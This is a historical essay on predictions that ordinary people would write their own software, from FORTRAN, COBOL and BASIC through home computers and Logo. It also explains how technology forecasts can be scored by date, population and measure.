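# Predictions That Everyone Would Program: Their Record Since BASIC, and Why Technology Forecasts Run Ahead of Events

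## What was predicted, and how to score a prediction about programming

Since the 1950s, people who build, sell and study computers have predicted that ordinary users would one day write their own software, leaving professional programmers with little to do. They predicted it when the first programming languages appeared, and again with home computers, the business tools of the 1980s and the AI systems that now write code from a description in plain English. The blog essay *Sixty-five years of "no more programmers"* (2026) goes back to COBOL, a business language that used English words where others used symbols. Some people hoped this would let managers read programs, and maybe write them. Managers never took it up, but many people who would not have called themselves programmers did end up writing programs of some kind. The essay concludes that the circle of people who program "got wider.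 It did not close." Whether the prediction came true therefore depends on exactly what each person predicted.

A program is a set of instructions that a computer carries out. *The State of the Art in End-User Software Engineering* (Ko, Abraham and colleagues, 2011), a survey of research on programming by non-professionals, adds that a program must also work on future values, unlike a sum done once by hand. A programming language is a notation exact enough for a machine to act on what a person writes in it. An end user uses software for some other purpose, such as teaching or bookkeeping, and is not paid to write it. End-user programming is when such a person makes or changes a program for their own needs, including by writing spreadsheet formulas. The result is self-made software, which is used by the person or small group that made it. Ready-made software is software that others make for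 many users and sell, rent out or offer for download.

Ko and colleagues define end-user programming by intent. By their definition, a professional who writes a throwaway script to find a bug is doing end-user programming, and an accountant stops doing it when a private spreadsheet becomes one that the whole office maintains. That definition suits research on software quality. But predictions about ordinary users concern who programs rather than their intent, so here the term covers only people who do not program for a living.

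### Three claims in one slogan

"Everyone will program" combines three claims: everyone will learn to program, users will make their own software, and the occupation of programmer will end.

Vee's *Understanding Computer Programming as a Literacy* traces the idea of everyone learning to program to the early 1960s. In 1961, the computer scientist Alan Perlis argued that every undergraduate should learn programming, just as they all learn to write. John Kemeny, who designed the BASIC language with Thomas Kurtz, later turned this recommendation into a forecast, saying that computer literacy would someday be "a condition for employment, possibly for survival". Also in 1961, Peter Elias expected nearly the opposite. He thought students would soon address the computer in such natural language that everyone would be instructing it, and programming courses would vanish for all but a moderate group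 of specialists.

Predictions that users will make their own software usually come with predictions that programmers will disappear. The title of an early-1980s book, *Application Development Without Programmers*, combines the two. The software developer Willison (2025) copied passages from the book onto his weblog, including a warning that many programmers would "instinctively resist" its methods. Herbert Simon, the economist and AI pioneer, predicted the disappearance of programmers without mentioning users. He called it far more likely that the programming occupation would become extinct than that it would become all-powerful, because computers would increasingly program themselves. Andrew Ng quotes this line in order to reject it, in a statement Willison also reproduced.

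Any of the three can come true without the others. A country could teach every child to program, and the children could still grow up to buy all their software from firms full of programmers. In the future Elias predicted, people make the software they need without learning to program. Professional programmers could still have work in that future if users mostly made small tools that nobody would have paid a professional to write. Ko and colleagues cite a projection that in 2012 more than 55 million people in the United States would use spreadsheets and databases at work, many of them writing formulas, compared with fewer than 3 million professional programmers. If Simon was right, software firms might dismiss their programmers while the public went on renting ready-made software.

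Everyone can depend on software even if most people never write any. Vee points out that in Britain written texts became central to society centuries before most people could read and write. On her account, code is now central to society too, but whether most people will learn to write it is an open question.

All three claims start from the premise that programming keeps getting easier. Elias concluded that there would be nothing left to learn, while Ng, citing the move from punched cards to keyboards and terminals, concludes that more people should learn to code. So even strong evidence that a new tool makes programming easier does not settle any of the three claims.

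### Date, population, measure

To score a forecast, a reader needs a deadline, the population it covers, and a way to measure whether it came true. Many forecasts lack at least one of these. In the lecture *Edge Master Class 2015*, Tetlock (2015), the psychologist who has run the largest studies of expert forecasting, describes pundits who say dramatic things but leave out the conditions, the time frame and the likelihood. He thinks this vagueness is a survival skill. Forecasting tournaments, which he helped develop, prevent it by requiring entrants to give an explicit probability for a well-defined outcome within a well-defined period.

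*How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser 2019) compares precise forecasts with vague ones. Anyone can check a 1980 forecast that the world's population would grow from 4.1 billion in 1975 to 6.35 billion in 2000. A 1964 forecast of a central data store "with wide access" between 1971 and 1991 is harder to check, because the decade in which the internet met that description depends on whether "wide access" means thousands of people or millions or billions. Precise forecasts can also be hard to check. A 1967 forecast gave the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, but the researchers who tried to check it found two sources that disagreed, one of which counted only from age 15. A forecast therefore needs to predict something that people will continue to measure, and the number of people who write programs for themselves is not a standard official statistic.

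Simon's line about extinction does badly on these tests because it has no date and only compares the likelihood of two outcomes. Extinction can be far more likely than total power even if neither ever happens, so the survival of programmers counts against his claim but does not strictly refute it.

Once a forecast is precise enough to score, it can miss in direction, in timing or in extent.

A prediction misses in direction when events move the opposite way. Edward Yourdon's 1992 book *Decline and Fall of the American Programmer* predicted that the American programmer would be extinct by the end of the decade, which specifies both a date and a population. According to the trade publication Datamation, nearly all trained American programmers had jobs as the 1990s closed, and many programming jobs did not require a degree. The population matters because American programmers could vanish if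 their work moved abroad, while the number of programmers worldwide stayed the same.

*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018), a study commissioned by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, provides a usable rule for scoring timing. A forecast succeeds if the event falls within 30 percent of the forecast's length on either side of the predicted date. For a forecast made in 1990 for 2000, that means between 1997 and 2003. The signed timing error is the year of the event minus the year predicted, so a positive number means that the forecaster expected the event too early. In 1958 Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion by 1968, so the rule allows 1965 to 1971. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, an error of +29 years on a ten-year forecast. The rule is lenient on long forecasts, since a thirty-year forecast has an eighteen-year window.

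Extent is how far the change went. Mullins gives the example of a forecast that solar cells would reach 40 percent efficiency by 2005, when they reached 36. She classes this as partly realized, which seems right, because simply calling it wrong would treat it the same as a forecast of which nothing came true.

In this report, an over-optimistic forecast is one that predicted something would come sooner, or spread further, than it did. The outcome need not be good. Yourdon's forecast was over-optimistic in this sense, even though the outcome he predicted would have been bad for most American programmers.

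### Capability and adoption

Forecasts about technology also confuse capability, which is what a device can do, with adoption, which is how many people come to use it for the purpose in question. Mullins illustrates the difference with flying cars. A forecast that they would exist by 2010 came true, because somebody had built one, but a forecast that they would be commonplace by then did not.

For programming, the capability question is whether an untrained person can make a working program with a given tool. The adoption question is how many untrained people do this for their own needs after the novelty has worn off. A demonstration can answer only the first question. Simon's 1965 statement that machines "will be capable, within twenty years" of any human work is about capability, while Kemeny's prediction about computer literacy is about adoption.

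In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, the roboticist Brooks argues that people make bad predictions because they confuse one time scale with another. He estimates that a new research idea takes ten to twenty years to become a solid laboratory demonstration. Hype follows its own, much faster schedule. Software then typically needs twenty years or more to reach mass use, even though copies cost nothing to make, because businesses wait to see how others fare or do not want to change how they work. Reshaping an economy takes over fifty years of deployment at scale. His example for software is the operating system Unix, which Bell Labs began in 1969; its free descendant Linux dates from 1991, and Microsoft adopted it only in 2012.

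These are rules of thumb from cases that Brooks picked himself, and a reader could pick faster ones. When a commenter on the post suggested that the cycles are getting shorter, Brooks replied that every earlier generation had thought so too. That is a fair warning, but it doesn't show whether the cycles are getting shorter. His distinction between the clocks is more reliable than the numbers he gives for them.

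### One forecast, three verdicts

Suppose someone predicts, "Within ten years most adults will make their own software." The date is clear, "most" presumably means more than half, and the population seems to be all adults, but the prediction lacks a measure of who makes their own software. Suppose also that a polling firm asks 1,000 adults in the year of the forecast, and another 1,000 ten years later, what they have done in the past twelve months. The figures are invented.

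| What counts as making software | Year 0 | Year 10 | Verdict at year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote code in a programming language | 4% | 7% | Clear miss |
| Wrote a spreadsheet formula | 46% | 52% | Hit |
| Had an AI system make a tool, then used it | 0% | 38% | Miss |

If code is the measure, the forecaster correctly predicted a rise but greatly overestimated its size. The rise was three percentage points, while the forecast required more than 46.

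Counting formulas as programming makes the forecast true, but that means little because nearly half of adults were already writing them. A score should always record the starting value. Mullins found an extreme case in a 1964 study, whose experts expected soldiers to have a light rocket-type weapon by 1984, even though the bazooka dates from 1942.

The AI row is the hardest to judge. If a further survey in year 12 finds 51 percent, the forecast came true two years late, which is a miss for a strict reader but a success under the 30 percent rule. The result also depends on which population the forecast covers. If 700 of the 1,000 people interviewed in year 10 use a computer at work, and all 380 who had an AI system make a tool are among them, then 54 percent of computer-using workers had made their own software by year 10. A forecaster who claims to have meant only people who use computers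 could then say the forecast was correct.

Anyone who looks at the table before defining programming can pick a definition that gives any verdict, so the definition has to come first. The best guide to it is the forecaster's own argument. Someone who argued from school curricula meant code, while someone who argued from AI tools did not. Ko and colleagues list examples of programming that include e-mail rules, heating schedules and setting a video recorder to tape a show. A definition that wide is reasonable for marking out a research field, but it is far too easy a test of the old predictions, because a household could pass it without owning a computer.

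### The trouble with famous failures

People usually write about failed predictions by collecting the most embarrassing ones. Muehlhauser observes that in most arguments about long-range forecasting, believers list a few forecasts that look prescient and sceptics list a few that failed badly. Neither list shows how often forecasters are right. Someone who made twenty forecasts, five of which failed, would look foolish if only those five were listed.

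Simon is the obvious example of a forecaster judged by his most famous quotations. People discussing AI hype routinely cite his chess forecast and his "any work that a man can do". Readers who know only those quotations would not guess that he also wrote a 1960 essay on what business would look like in 1985, in which he expected people to keep their advantage in flexible problem-solving, in using their senses and hands, and in moving over rough ground. The economist Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, judged that the essay's predictions "hold up remarkably well". Langlois is a sympathetic reader who built his own argument on the essay, and he did not count hits and misses.

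Some famous predictions that seem wrong are too vague to score. In 2007 Steve Ballmer, then head of Microsoft, said there was "no chance" that the iPhone would get "any significant market share". Shortform, in a summary of Tetlock's book *Superforecasting*, notes that this can't be judged because Ballmer never said what share would be significant.

The remedy is a track record, meaning the full list of someone's forecasts with the outcome of each. Few people keep one. Brooks dated a set of predictions on January 1, 2018 and has reviewed them in public every January since. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he explains that he retired the long tables in 2026, partly because many things had gone in directions nobody expected. Mullins had to rebuild the record from documents, and took as many forecasts as possible from each to avoid selection bias. Her team could establish the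 outcomes of only 435 of the 761 forecasts.

No such list exists for predictions about programming, so the history that follows goes period by period and tool by tool rather than starting from the best-known blunders. It covers forecasts whose wording survives, including those that came true or proved too cautious, sorts them by claim, and compares them with what users and programmers went on to do. A forecast without a date is judged on its direction at most. Cases chosen this way can show how particular predictions went wrong or right, but they cannot yield a failure rate, because nobody knows how many forecasts have left no trace. The only evidence on rates comes from the handful of studies that have counted technology forecasts systematically.

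## FORTRAN, COBOL and BASIC: programming for non-specialists, 1954–1975

In November 1954 a small group at IBM described FORTRAN, a system they had not yet built that would turn mathematical formulas into instructions for a computer. *Preliminary Report* (Backus, Herrick and Ziller, 1954) predicted that FORTRAN "should virtually eliminate coding and debugging". At the time, programming meant working out a procedure for solving a problem, coding meant only writing that procedure out as instructions for a particular machine, and debugging meant finding and correcting the mistakes. Programmers would still have to plan the procedure, so this was a smaller claim than the later ones about programmers disappearing.

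The claim was still bold, and the group gave figures to support it. Of every dollar an organisation spent on solving an average problem, less than 25 cents went on analysis and programming, more than 25 cents on paying people to code and debug, about 25 cents on machine time for debugging, and about 25 cents on the run that produced the answer. Without coding and debugging, the same problem would cost less than half as much.

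John Backus, who led the FORTRAN project, and his colleagues also expected the language to open IBM's new scientific computer, the 704, to a much wider range of people. A user who knew mathematics already knew much of what FORTRAN required. Backus later wrote in *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III* that one goal was to let engineers and scientists write their own programs. This was end-user programming, although the end users were highly trained.

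### What a compiler does

FORTRAN consisted of a language and a compiler, which is a program that translates what a person writes into machine instructions. When the system was ready in 1957, Backus, Beeber and colleagues, in *The FORTRAN Automatic Coding System*, introduced it with a formula for one root of a quadratic equation. The programmer writes the whole calculation as a single statement:

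`ROOT = (-(B/2.0) + SQRTF((B/2.0)**2 - A*C))/A`

One asterisk means multiplication, two mean "to the power of", and SQRTF is the square root. The 704 could not act on this line directly, because each of its instructions did only one small thing, such as adding two numbers or copying a number into memory. The compiler had to turn the formula into a sequence of steps like the one below. The steps are simplified, and several would take two or three real instructions. H, S and P are spare places in memory.

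| Step | What the machine does | Result if A = 2, B = −10, C = 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Divide B by 2 and store the result in H | −5 |
| 2 | Multiply H by itself and store the result in S | 25 |
| 3 | Multiply A by C and store the result in P | 24 |
| 4 | Subtract P from S | 1 |
| 5 | Go to the square-root routine and return with its answer | 1 |
| 6 | Subtract H | 6 |
| 7 | Divide by A | 3 |
| 8 | Store the result in ROOT | 3 |

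A good coder would notice that B/2 occurs twice and calculate it only once. The FORTRAN compiler did this too, and it squared B/2 by multiplying it by itself rather than by calling the slower routine for powers.

Before FORTRAN, a person had to choose each of these steps and remember what was in each place in memory. FORTRAN removed that work, but the user still had to pick the right formula and write it exactly. The equation in the table has a second root, 2, and a user who needed that one would have got 3 without any warning.

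The 1957 paper describes a larger job that shows the same division of labour. After a one-day course and some more time with the manual, a programmer wrote a program of 47 statements in four hours. The compiler turned them into about 1,000 instructions in six minutes. The output was wrong, so the programmer traced the error to a statement he had written, corrected it and ran the program again successfully. He estimated that coding the job by hand might have taken three days, plus an unknown time for debugging. Backus and colleagues warned that a single case chosen by a system's own makers is seldom a good measure of its usefulness. The example is still good evidence that programmers using FORTRAN had to debug their work, since it contained a bug even though the makers chose it.

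By then the claim had become more modest. The 1957 paper predicted that coding and debugging would fall to less than a fifth of what they had been. IBM's *Fortran Programmers Primer*, the beginner's manual, said only that the system should "reduce substantially" the time needed to produce a program. In his history Backus called the 1954 view of debugging "hopelessly optimistic". The group had expected so few errors that the first release was poor at detecting badly formed statements. The operator's manual devoted 32 pages to the ways the machine might stop, and its advice for many of them was to get off the machine, correct the formula and start again.

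### A late compiler that users adopted quickly

The group was also wrong about its own schedule. In talks to IBM's customers in late 1954 and early 1955, they said the compiler would be ready in about six months. According to Backus, it stayed about six months away until they released it in April 1957. Counting from January 1955, it was about 21 months late on a six-month forecast, for which the 30 percent rule allows an error of less than two months either way. Some of the delay came from work nobody had foreseen. In February 1955 three teams were working on what they believed was most of the compiler, which had six sections when it was finished. They then found that it was hard to assign the 704's three index registers well, which the machine used to step through lists of numbers.

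One forecast in the 1954 report, that FORTRAN programs would run about as fast as hand-coded ones, came true although few people had believed it. Earlier systems for "automatic programming" had slowed computers down by a factor of five or ten, and their promoters had advertised them as having almost human abilities to understand what the user needed. IBM's customers had heard such promises before and were especially doubtful of this one. Backus admitted that the group had made it "on the basis more of faith than of knowledge". Yet the compiler handled loops so efficiently that its output startled programmers, and other compilers did not match it until the middle or late 1960s. Dismissing the whole report because of its claim about debugging would therefore have been a mistake.

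FORTRAN was adopted quickly. In April 1958, a year after its release, a survey of 26 organisations with a 704 found that over half used it for more than half of their problems. By that autumn it was producing more than half the instructions for about 66 machines. This second figure overstates how much of the programming was done in FORTRAN, because at 21 instructions per statement, half of all instructions would come from about one in twenty of the lines that people wrote. The survey does show that a programming tool can spread in a year when its users already have the machine and the problems, and are already paying for coding. Brooks's figure of twenty years for software to reach mass use is a poor guide to a market of 66 computers. Neither FORTRAN figure shows how many users were engineers and scientists writing their own programs, and how many were professional programmers who had changed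 tools.

### COBOL and the manager who would read programs

COBOL followed in 1960 and applied the same idea to business. Its designers used English words because many people in offices had no use for algebra. *Sixty-five years of "no more programmers"* gives the example of `MOVE amount TO total`. According to the essay, the designers wanted a language for inexperienced programmers "even at the expense of power". The hope that managers would read and write programs, and so break the programmers' monopoly, went further than this official aim, because even inexperienced programmers are people whose job is programming.

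The example also shows why English words helped managers less than people hoped. `MOVE amount TO total` replaces the old total with a copy of the amount and leaves the original amount in place. A manager might suppose that it adds the amount to the total, or that it removes the amount from where it was. The reader has to learn the actual rule, just as a reader of FORTRAN has to learn what two asterisks mean. English wording makes a program less forbidding and helps someone who already knows roughly what the program does, but it does not supply the exact rules needed to write or debug one.

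### Simon's machines and the growing number of programmers

Herbert Simon expected far more than the makers of either language. In a 1957 speech written with his colleague Allen Newell, he said that there were already "machines that think, that learn, and that create" and that their abilities would increase rapidly. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes the passage. In the same period, Simon predicted that machines would be capable of any human work within twenty years, though sources disagree about the date. *Sixty-five years of "no more programmers"* gives 1965, while *This week in The History of AI* attributes the forecast to his 1960 book *The New Science of Management Decision*. The deadline was therefore 1980 or 1985. Even with the later date and the 30 percent rule, the forecast expired in 1991, when computers could not do most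 office or construction work.

In his 1960 essay about business in 1985, Simon used comparative advantage to predict how work would be divided between people and machines. Under this economic principle, work should go to whoever is relatively better at it. Langlois gives the example of two people, one of whom is better at both management and secretarial work. It can still make sense to give all the secretarial work to the other person if the first one's lead is greater in management. By the same reasoning, a firm could still have good reason to employ people even if a computer could do every job there. Simon's forecast that machines would be able to program was therefore separate from his forecast that programmers would disappear.

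The programming occupation soon grew, contrary to his remark about its extinction. There were no computer programmers in 1945. By 1967, according to *Letting the Computer Boys Take Over*, a history of the occupation, industry observers counted at least 100,000 in the United States and saw an immediate need for 50,000 more. *Fortune* magazine wrote that competition for them had made programming "probably the country's highest paid technological occupation".

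This happened while compilers were removing much of the work that programmers had done in 1954. The most likely explanation is that people wanted far more programs. Ware (1966), in *Future Computer Technology and Its Impact*, estimated that all the computers in the United States together could perform about 500,000 additions per second in 1955 and about 200 million in 1965, a 400-fold increase. Every new machine needed programs. Cheaper programming also made more problems worth solving. The FORTRAN group had expected this in 1954, when they wrote that scientists would find it easier to experiment with mathematical models. These figures do not separate the effect of cheaper machines from that of cheaper programming.

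More powerful machines did not make programming easy either, because people used them to attempt larger tasks. In his 1972 lecture *The Humble Programmer*, the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra recalled a "naive expectation" from the early years that better machines would make it easy. Many people then thought of programming as a way of squeezing calculations into inadequate equipment.

### Asimov's pupils and Ware's drivers

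In August 1964 the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov toured the New York World's Fair and imagined the fair of 2014. In *Visit to the World's Fair of 2014*, Asimov (1964) expected that by then machines would do nearly all routine jobs better than people could. People would become "largely a race of machine tenders", and schools would have to prepare them for this work. All high-school students would learn binary arithmetic and train "to perfection" in computer languages descended from FORTRAN.

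In a talk in November 1965, Willis Ware, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, argued that the new users of computers would not have to be "programmers of the traditional kind". He admitted that programming had always been slow and expensive, but said hardware was getting so cheap that designers could use computing power to make machines convenient, with languages that would seem natural to a novice. He compared the new users to drivers, most of whom know little about the engine and would not drive better if they knew more.

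Asimov's forecast had a date, a population and something close to a measure, and it was wrong. Schools in 2014 were nowhere near training every pupil to perfection in a programming language. Ware's comparison shows the gap in his reasoning: even if most people work with machines, they don't necessarily need to know how to instruct them, just as a world full of cars doesn't need everyone to be a mechanic. Asimov admitted he was guessing ("I don't know, but I can guess"), and other guesses in the article were good, such as that robots would exist in 2014 but be neither common nor very good.

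Ware came closer, but how close depends on what he meant. If he meant that people would be able to use computers without programming them, he was right. Gizmodo's *The Promise of the Future Was That You Wouldn't Have to Code* reads him this way, and its writer, who had given up on learning to code as a child, was glad that this promise "panned out". But Ware also wrote about languages that would match each user's training and way of thinking, which suggests that he expected people to give computers new tasks in their own terms, as Peter Elias had imagined in 1961. If so, his forecast was far too early. Ready-made software did most to make computers usable by people who could not program, and it fits Ware's comparison with cars better than his remarks about language.

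He also expected computing power to be available too early, from the early 1970s, to anyone who needed or wanted it, through a terminal or a small machine of their own. Small personal machines began to sell in numbers only after 1975. He was more careful about the 1980s, saying that he was suggesting what technology could make possible, and that politics, society and investment would decide what happened.

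### BASIC at Dartmouth

John Kemeny and Thomas Kurtz, mathematicians at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire, tried to teach programming to people who had no professional reason to learn it. In the late 1950s Dartmouth had no computer. Kurtz would put his punched cards in a steel box, take the 6:20 morning train to use the computer at MIT, and wait two or three hours for the printout. If one card had a mistake, he might have to make the trip again. Even users with a computer nearby handed in their programs and often waited hours or days between runs.

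Time-sharing removed the wait. Each user sat at a terminal, an electric typewriter connected to the central computer, and the computer worked briefly on each person's program before going on to the next. If it gave 20 users a tenth of a second each, it would return to everyone every two seconds, and a student who took a minute to type a line would hardly notice the others. Students could correct a mistake and try again immediately.

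Dartmouth also needed a simpler language. Kurtz found FORTRAN "just too complicated" because it was full of punctuation rules that had no obvious purpose, so people would forget them. Science and engineering students would learn about computers anyway, and Vee reports in *Thomas Kurtz, BASIC, and computing for everyone*, citing an interview with Kurtz, that he and Kemeny wanted to reach the other 75 percent. In a 1963 memo, Kurtz set the rule that they would choose simplicity wherever it conflicted with efficiency. The FORTRAN group had instead put most of its effort into speed, because it feared that customers would reject the compiler if its programs ran only half as fast as hand-coded ones. Machine time mattered more to an organisation paying for a 704 than to a history student who wanted to run a small program.

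The result was BASIC, the Beginner's All-Purpose Symbolic Instruction Code. Every statement starts with an English word, and the line numbers give the order. This short program prints a table that converts Celsius temperatures to Fahrenheit:

```
10 FOR C = 0 TO 100 STEP 10
20 LET F = 1.8 * C + 32
30 PRINT C, F
40 NEXT C
50 END
```

Line 10 sets C to 0 and starts a loop that raises it to 100 in steps of 10. Line 20 calculates the Fahrenheit value and stores it in F. Line 30 prints both numbers side by side. Line 40 adds 10 to C and goes back to line 20, but if C would pass 100, the computer goes on to line 50 and stops. When the student types RUN, the terminal prints eleven lines, from 0 and 32 to 100 and 212. To use steps of 5, the student retypes line 10 and runs the program again.

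According to Vee, a beginner could learn this much from a couple of lectures or a manual. Students still had to understand loops and variables, which were new to most of them, but BASIC removed most of the other difficulties.

The first BASIC programs ran at four in the morning on May 1, 1964, on a system that undergraduates had largely written. By that autumn, hundreds of students were using BASIC on 20 terminals around campus, according to Dartmouth's *Remembering Computing Legend Thomas Kurtz*. The college charged them nothing and let them write whatever they liked, including games such as a 1965 program that plays American football. These students were making software because they wanted it, which few people outside computing had been able to do before.

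Dartmouth therefore showed that people without technical training could write working programs if they had a simple language and immediate results. It was weaker evidence that people elsewhere would take up programming. The students attended an elite college that at the time admitted only men, their computing was free, and two enthusiastic professors were on hand to help. Few people elsewhere had any of these advantages.

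### Kemeny's predictions and their scores

In his 1972 book *Man and the Computer*, Kemeny recalled that he and his Dartmouth colleagues had "envisaged the possibility of millions of people writing their own computer programs". His own career had given him reason for optimism. At Los Alamos during the war, he was one of 20 operators who solved equations for the atomic bomb on punched-card calculators, and each result took two or three weeks. By 1970, he wrote, one undergraduate with a time-sharing terminal could do in an afternoon what that team had done in a year.

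The sentence about millions of programmers describes a possibility and gives no date, so it is hard to score. Kurtz once estimated that five million people worldwide could write BASIC programs before Bill Gates "got into the action", which he did in 1975, when he and Paul Allen wrote a version for an early home computer. If Kurtz was right, the hope came true within about ten years. But he was judging his own invention, and his number looks high. He counted about 80 time-sharing systems in the United States that offered BASIC, and five million people would be more than 60,000 for each. Including systems abroad would lower the average, but probably not to anywhere near the hundreds who used Dartmouth's system in its first autumn. Kemeny also had in mind people writing their own programs, which is a stricter test than knowing how to write one.

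Other predictions in the book are easier to check. Michaelides (2004), in *Kemeny's Crystal Ball*, checked nine of them for Dartmouth's alumni magazine and found that five were right, two were wrong and two were partly right.

| Kemeny's prediction in 1972 | Verdict in 2004 |
|---|---|
| Computer memories that hold the largest library in the world, within a generation | Hit |
| Huge computer networks within a decade | Hit |
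| A personalised *New York Times* for each reader | Hit |
| Computer control of all Manhattan's traffic lights | Hit |
| Video telephones that change where people work | Hit |
| Millions of Americans doing serious research from home by 1990, through nine computing centres | Partly right |
| Customers searching a local store's stock by computer | Partly right |
| Typing a name and address on a telephone to place a call | Miss |
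| Computers ten times as fast by 1990 | Miss |

This is a good record, although Michaelides marked it generously, counting the video telephones as a hit while granting that people who worked from home did not need them. Kemeny called the personalised newspaper "entirely feasible" and wrote that a computer "could" control the traffic lights. These were forecasts of what computers could do, which are easier to get right than forecasts of what people will adopt. Most of the nine predictions had no deadline and had 32 years to come true. The list also leaves out the prediction that millions of people would write programs.

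Kemeny's forecast of computer speed is unusual because it was too low. He did "not expect a spectacular increase" and thought a factor of ten by 1990 reasonable. According to the tally, computers were 2,250 times as fast 25 years after the prediction, or around 1997. If they improved at a steady rate, they gained about 36 percent a year and were ten times as fast by about 1980, a timing error of −10 years, and roughly 260 times as fast by 1990. Kemeny's error probably did not come from ignorance of the trend. Ware had told his audience in 1965 that speed had increased about 200-fold in ten years and would probably do so again by 1975.

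Kemeny was too optimistic about how quickly people would take up computing. He predicted that within 20 years a national network would make every home a "mini university", and he expected simple programming languages to transform education. According to the obituary essay *John G. Kemeny*, in the 1980s he was "furious and frustrated" at how slowly schools were taking up programming. Between 1983 and 1985 he and Kurtz produced a new version of BASIC to help. Yet the essay also reports that 10 to 12 million schoolchildren had learned BASIC by the late 1980s.

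## Home computers and the computer literacy movement, 1972–1995

Many children who learned BASIC in the 1980s used a small computer that a family or school could own. The Commodore 64, which went on sale in 1982, plugged into a television set and within seconds showed the BASIC prompt, which was the word READY and a flashing cursor. BASIC was stored in a permanent memory chip, so the machine could run whatever program its owner typed in. Owners normally typed the BASIC command LOAD even to play a game they had bought.

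When Apple, Commodore and Tandy began selling home computers in 1977, shops had little software to offer, so magazines printed programs for readers to type in. A long game took hours to enter, and one wrong character could stop it from working, so readers had to hunt for mistakes. Some of them noticed that changing `L = 3` to `L = 9` gave them nine lives. Changing that line was a small piece of end-user programming, whereas typing in the printed program was only copying. People who bought a home computer in 1982 had a programming language in front of them every time they switched it on, but buying the machine did not make them programmers.

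The best-known predictions of the period came from researchers and teachers who hoped programming would change how children learn. They said little about whether professional programmers would keep their jobs.

### Kay's Dynabook

In *A Personal Computer for Children of All Ages* (1972), Alan Kay of the Xerox research centre in Palo Alto, California, described the Dynabook, an imaginary computer the size of a notebook. It would weigh less than four pounds and store about 500 pages of text. Kay counted 21 chips at about $14 each, or $294 for the electronics, and set a target price of $500.

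Kay explained the Dynabook's purpose with a story about a child who learns what coordinates are for because she wants a better game. Nine-year-olds Beth and Jimmy are using their Dynabooks to play a space battle game that Beth wrote. Beth finds it too easy, so they decide to add a sun whose gravity pulls on the ships. Her first attempt sends her ship "all over the place". She then learns to put the sun at zero on both axes and to subtract a little from the ship's horizontal and vertical speeds, depending on its position. A ship to the right of the sun has a positive horizontal position, so the subtraction pulls it left.

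Kay expected adults to program too, and imagined that one of the first programs an owner wrote would filter out advertising. He asked readers to treat his 1972 paper as science fiction, but also wrote that current trends "almost guarantee" that many of its ideas would happen soon. Five years later, *Personal Dynamic Media* (Kay and Goldberg, 1977) still described a notebook-sized machine that "could be owned by everyone".

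The hardware arrived decades later. Apple's first iPad, released in 2010, weighed about a pound and a half and cost $499, far below Kay's target after adjusting for 38 years of inflation. The essay *Notes on the Dynabook* says many of Kay's ideas look ordinary today because they "won". The portable screen and the networked library did, but the iPad came with no tool for writing programs on it. Most people who wanted to block advertising installed a filter that someone else had written.

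### Two meanings of computer literacy

Arthur Luehrmann taught at Dartmouth, where his first-year students wrote programs of 10 or 20 lines to plot orbits from Newton's laws. In *Should the Computer Teach the Student, or Vice-Versa?* (1972), he asked how much longer a "computer illiterate" would be considered educated. He told a parable about a nation that invents writing but at first uses it in schools only so that cheap assistants can read great teachers' lectures aloud. The pupils are not taught to read. He thought schools were wasting computers in the same way by using them to drill pupils. In a passage that Creative Computing reprinted in 1977, he called computing "a new and fundamental intellectual resource" and argued that students should learn to use it themselves. Every school in the parable eventually teaches every pupil to read and write, so he was implying a forecast as well as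 a policy.

The phrase "computer literacy" caught on, but it soon had a meaning that a school could satisfy without any pupil writing a program. *What Is Computer Literacy?* (Moursund, 1977) defined it as non-technical and low-technical knowledge of what computers can and cannot do, and of their effects on society, work and education.

For a while many American schools chose to teach programming. Fishman, in *Fad or fountainhead?*, cites a Johns Hopkins study which found that within eight years of the microcomputer's introduction, more than half the country's schools had bought at least one. Schools that had bought computers for drill were turning towards programming. But the machines were scarce. Pea and Kurland (1984), in *Logo Programming and the Development of Planning Skills*, cite a figure of 183 pupils per computer in the elementary schools that had any. If each computer was in use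 for 25 hours a week, pupils got an average of about eight minutes a week each.

Thirty years after his parable, Luehrmann (2002) judged in *Should the computer teach the student…* that the battle for programming in the general curriculum was "pretty much lost". Most school computers were in a lab, where pupils learned to use word processors and spreadsheets. He blamed VisiCalc, the first spreadsheet program, which did in a minute the sorting and tabulating that pupils had worked hard to program. He also blamed Advanced Placement computer science, a college-level course for high schools that turned programming into a subject for future specialists. He had warned its organisers of this in 1980.

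His own account may contain a better explanation. He wanted programming taught inside physics, mathematics and other subjects, as at Dartmouth, and he admitted that this was "monumentally difficult" because teachers teach what they were taught. That obstacle would have existed even without the spreadsheet. Seymour Papert, a mathematician who helped create the children's language Logo, blamed administrators. He told Education Week (1993) that in 1980 a school's computer was usually in the hands of "a visionary teacher", but that administrators then moved the machines into labs.

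### Papert and Logo

Logo began in 1967 at the research firm Bolt, Beranek and Newman, where Wallace Feurzeig, Papert, Cynthia Solomon and others created it as a language for working with words and lists. Papert's group at MIT later added the "turtle", which was either a small robot or a shape on the screen. FORWARD 100 moves it 100 steps, and RIGHT 90 turns it through a right angle. A child can then teach it a new word:

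```
TO SQUARE
REPEAT 4 [FORWARD 100 RIGHT 90]
END
```

After this, typing SQUARE draws a square, and the child can use SQUARE in a longer program that draws a house. The roof is an equilateral triangle with 60-degree corners, so a child may well try RIGHT 60, but the turtle then draws half a hexagon. To draw the triangle, it has to turn through the outside angle, which is 120 degrees. The child sees the mistake at once and has a reason to work out what caused it.

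In *Mindstorms*, Papert (1980) drew large conclusions from watching hundreds of children program. Schools were using the computer to "program the child", and he wanted the child to program the computer instead. He wrote that under the right conditions all children would become proficient programmers, and that learning to program could change how they learned everything else. They would pick up mathematics the way children pick up French by living in France. He expected schools "as we know them today" to have no place in the future.

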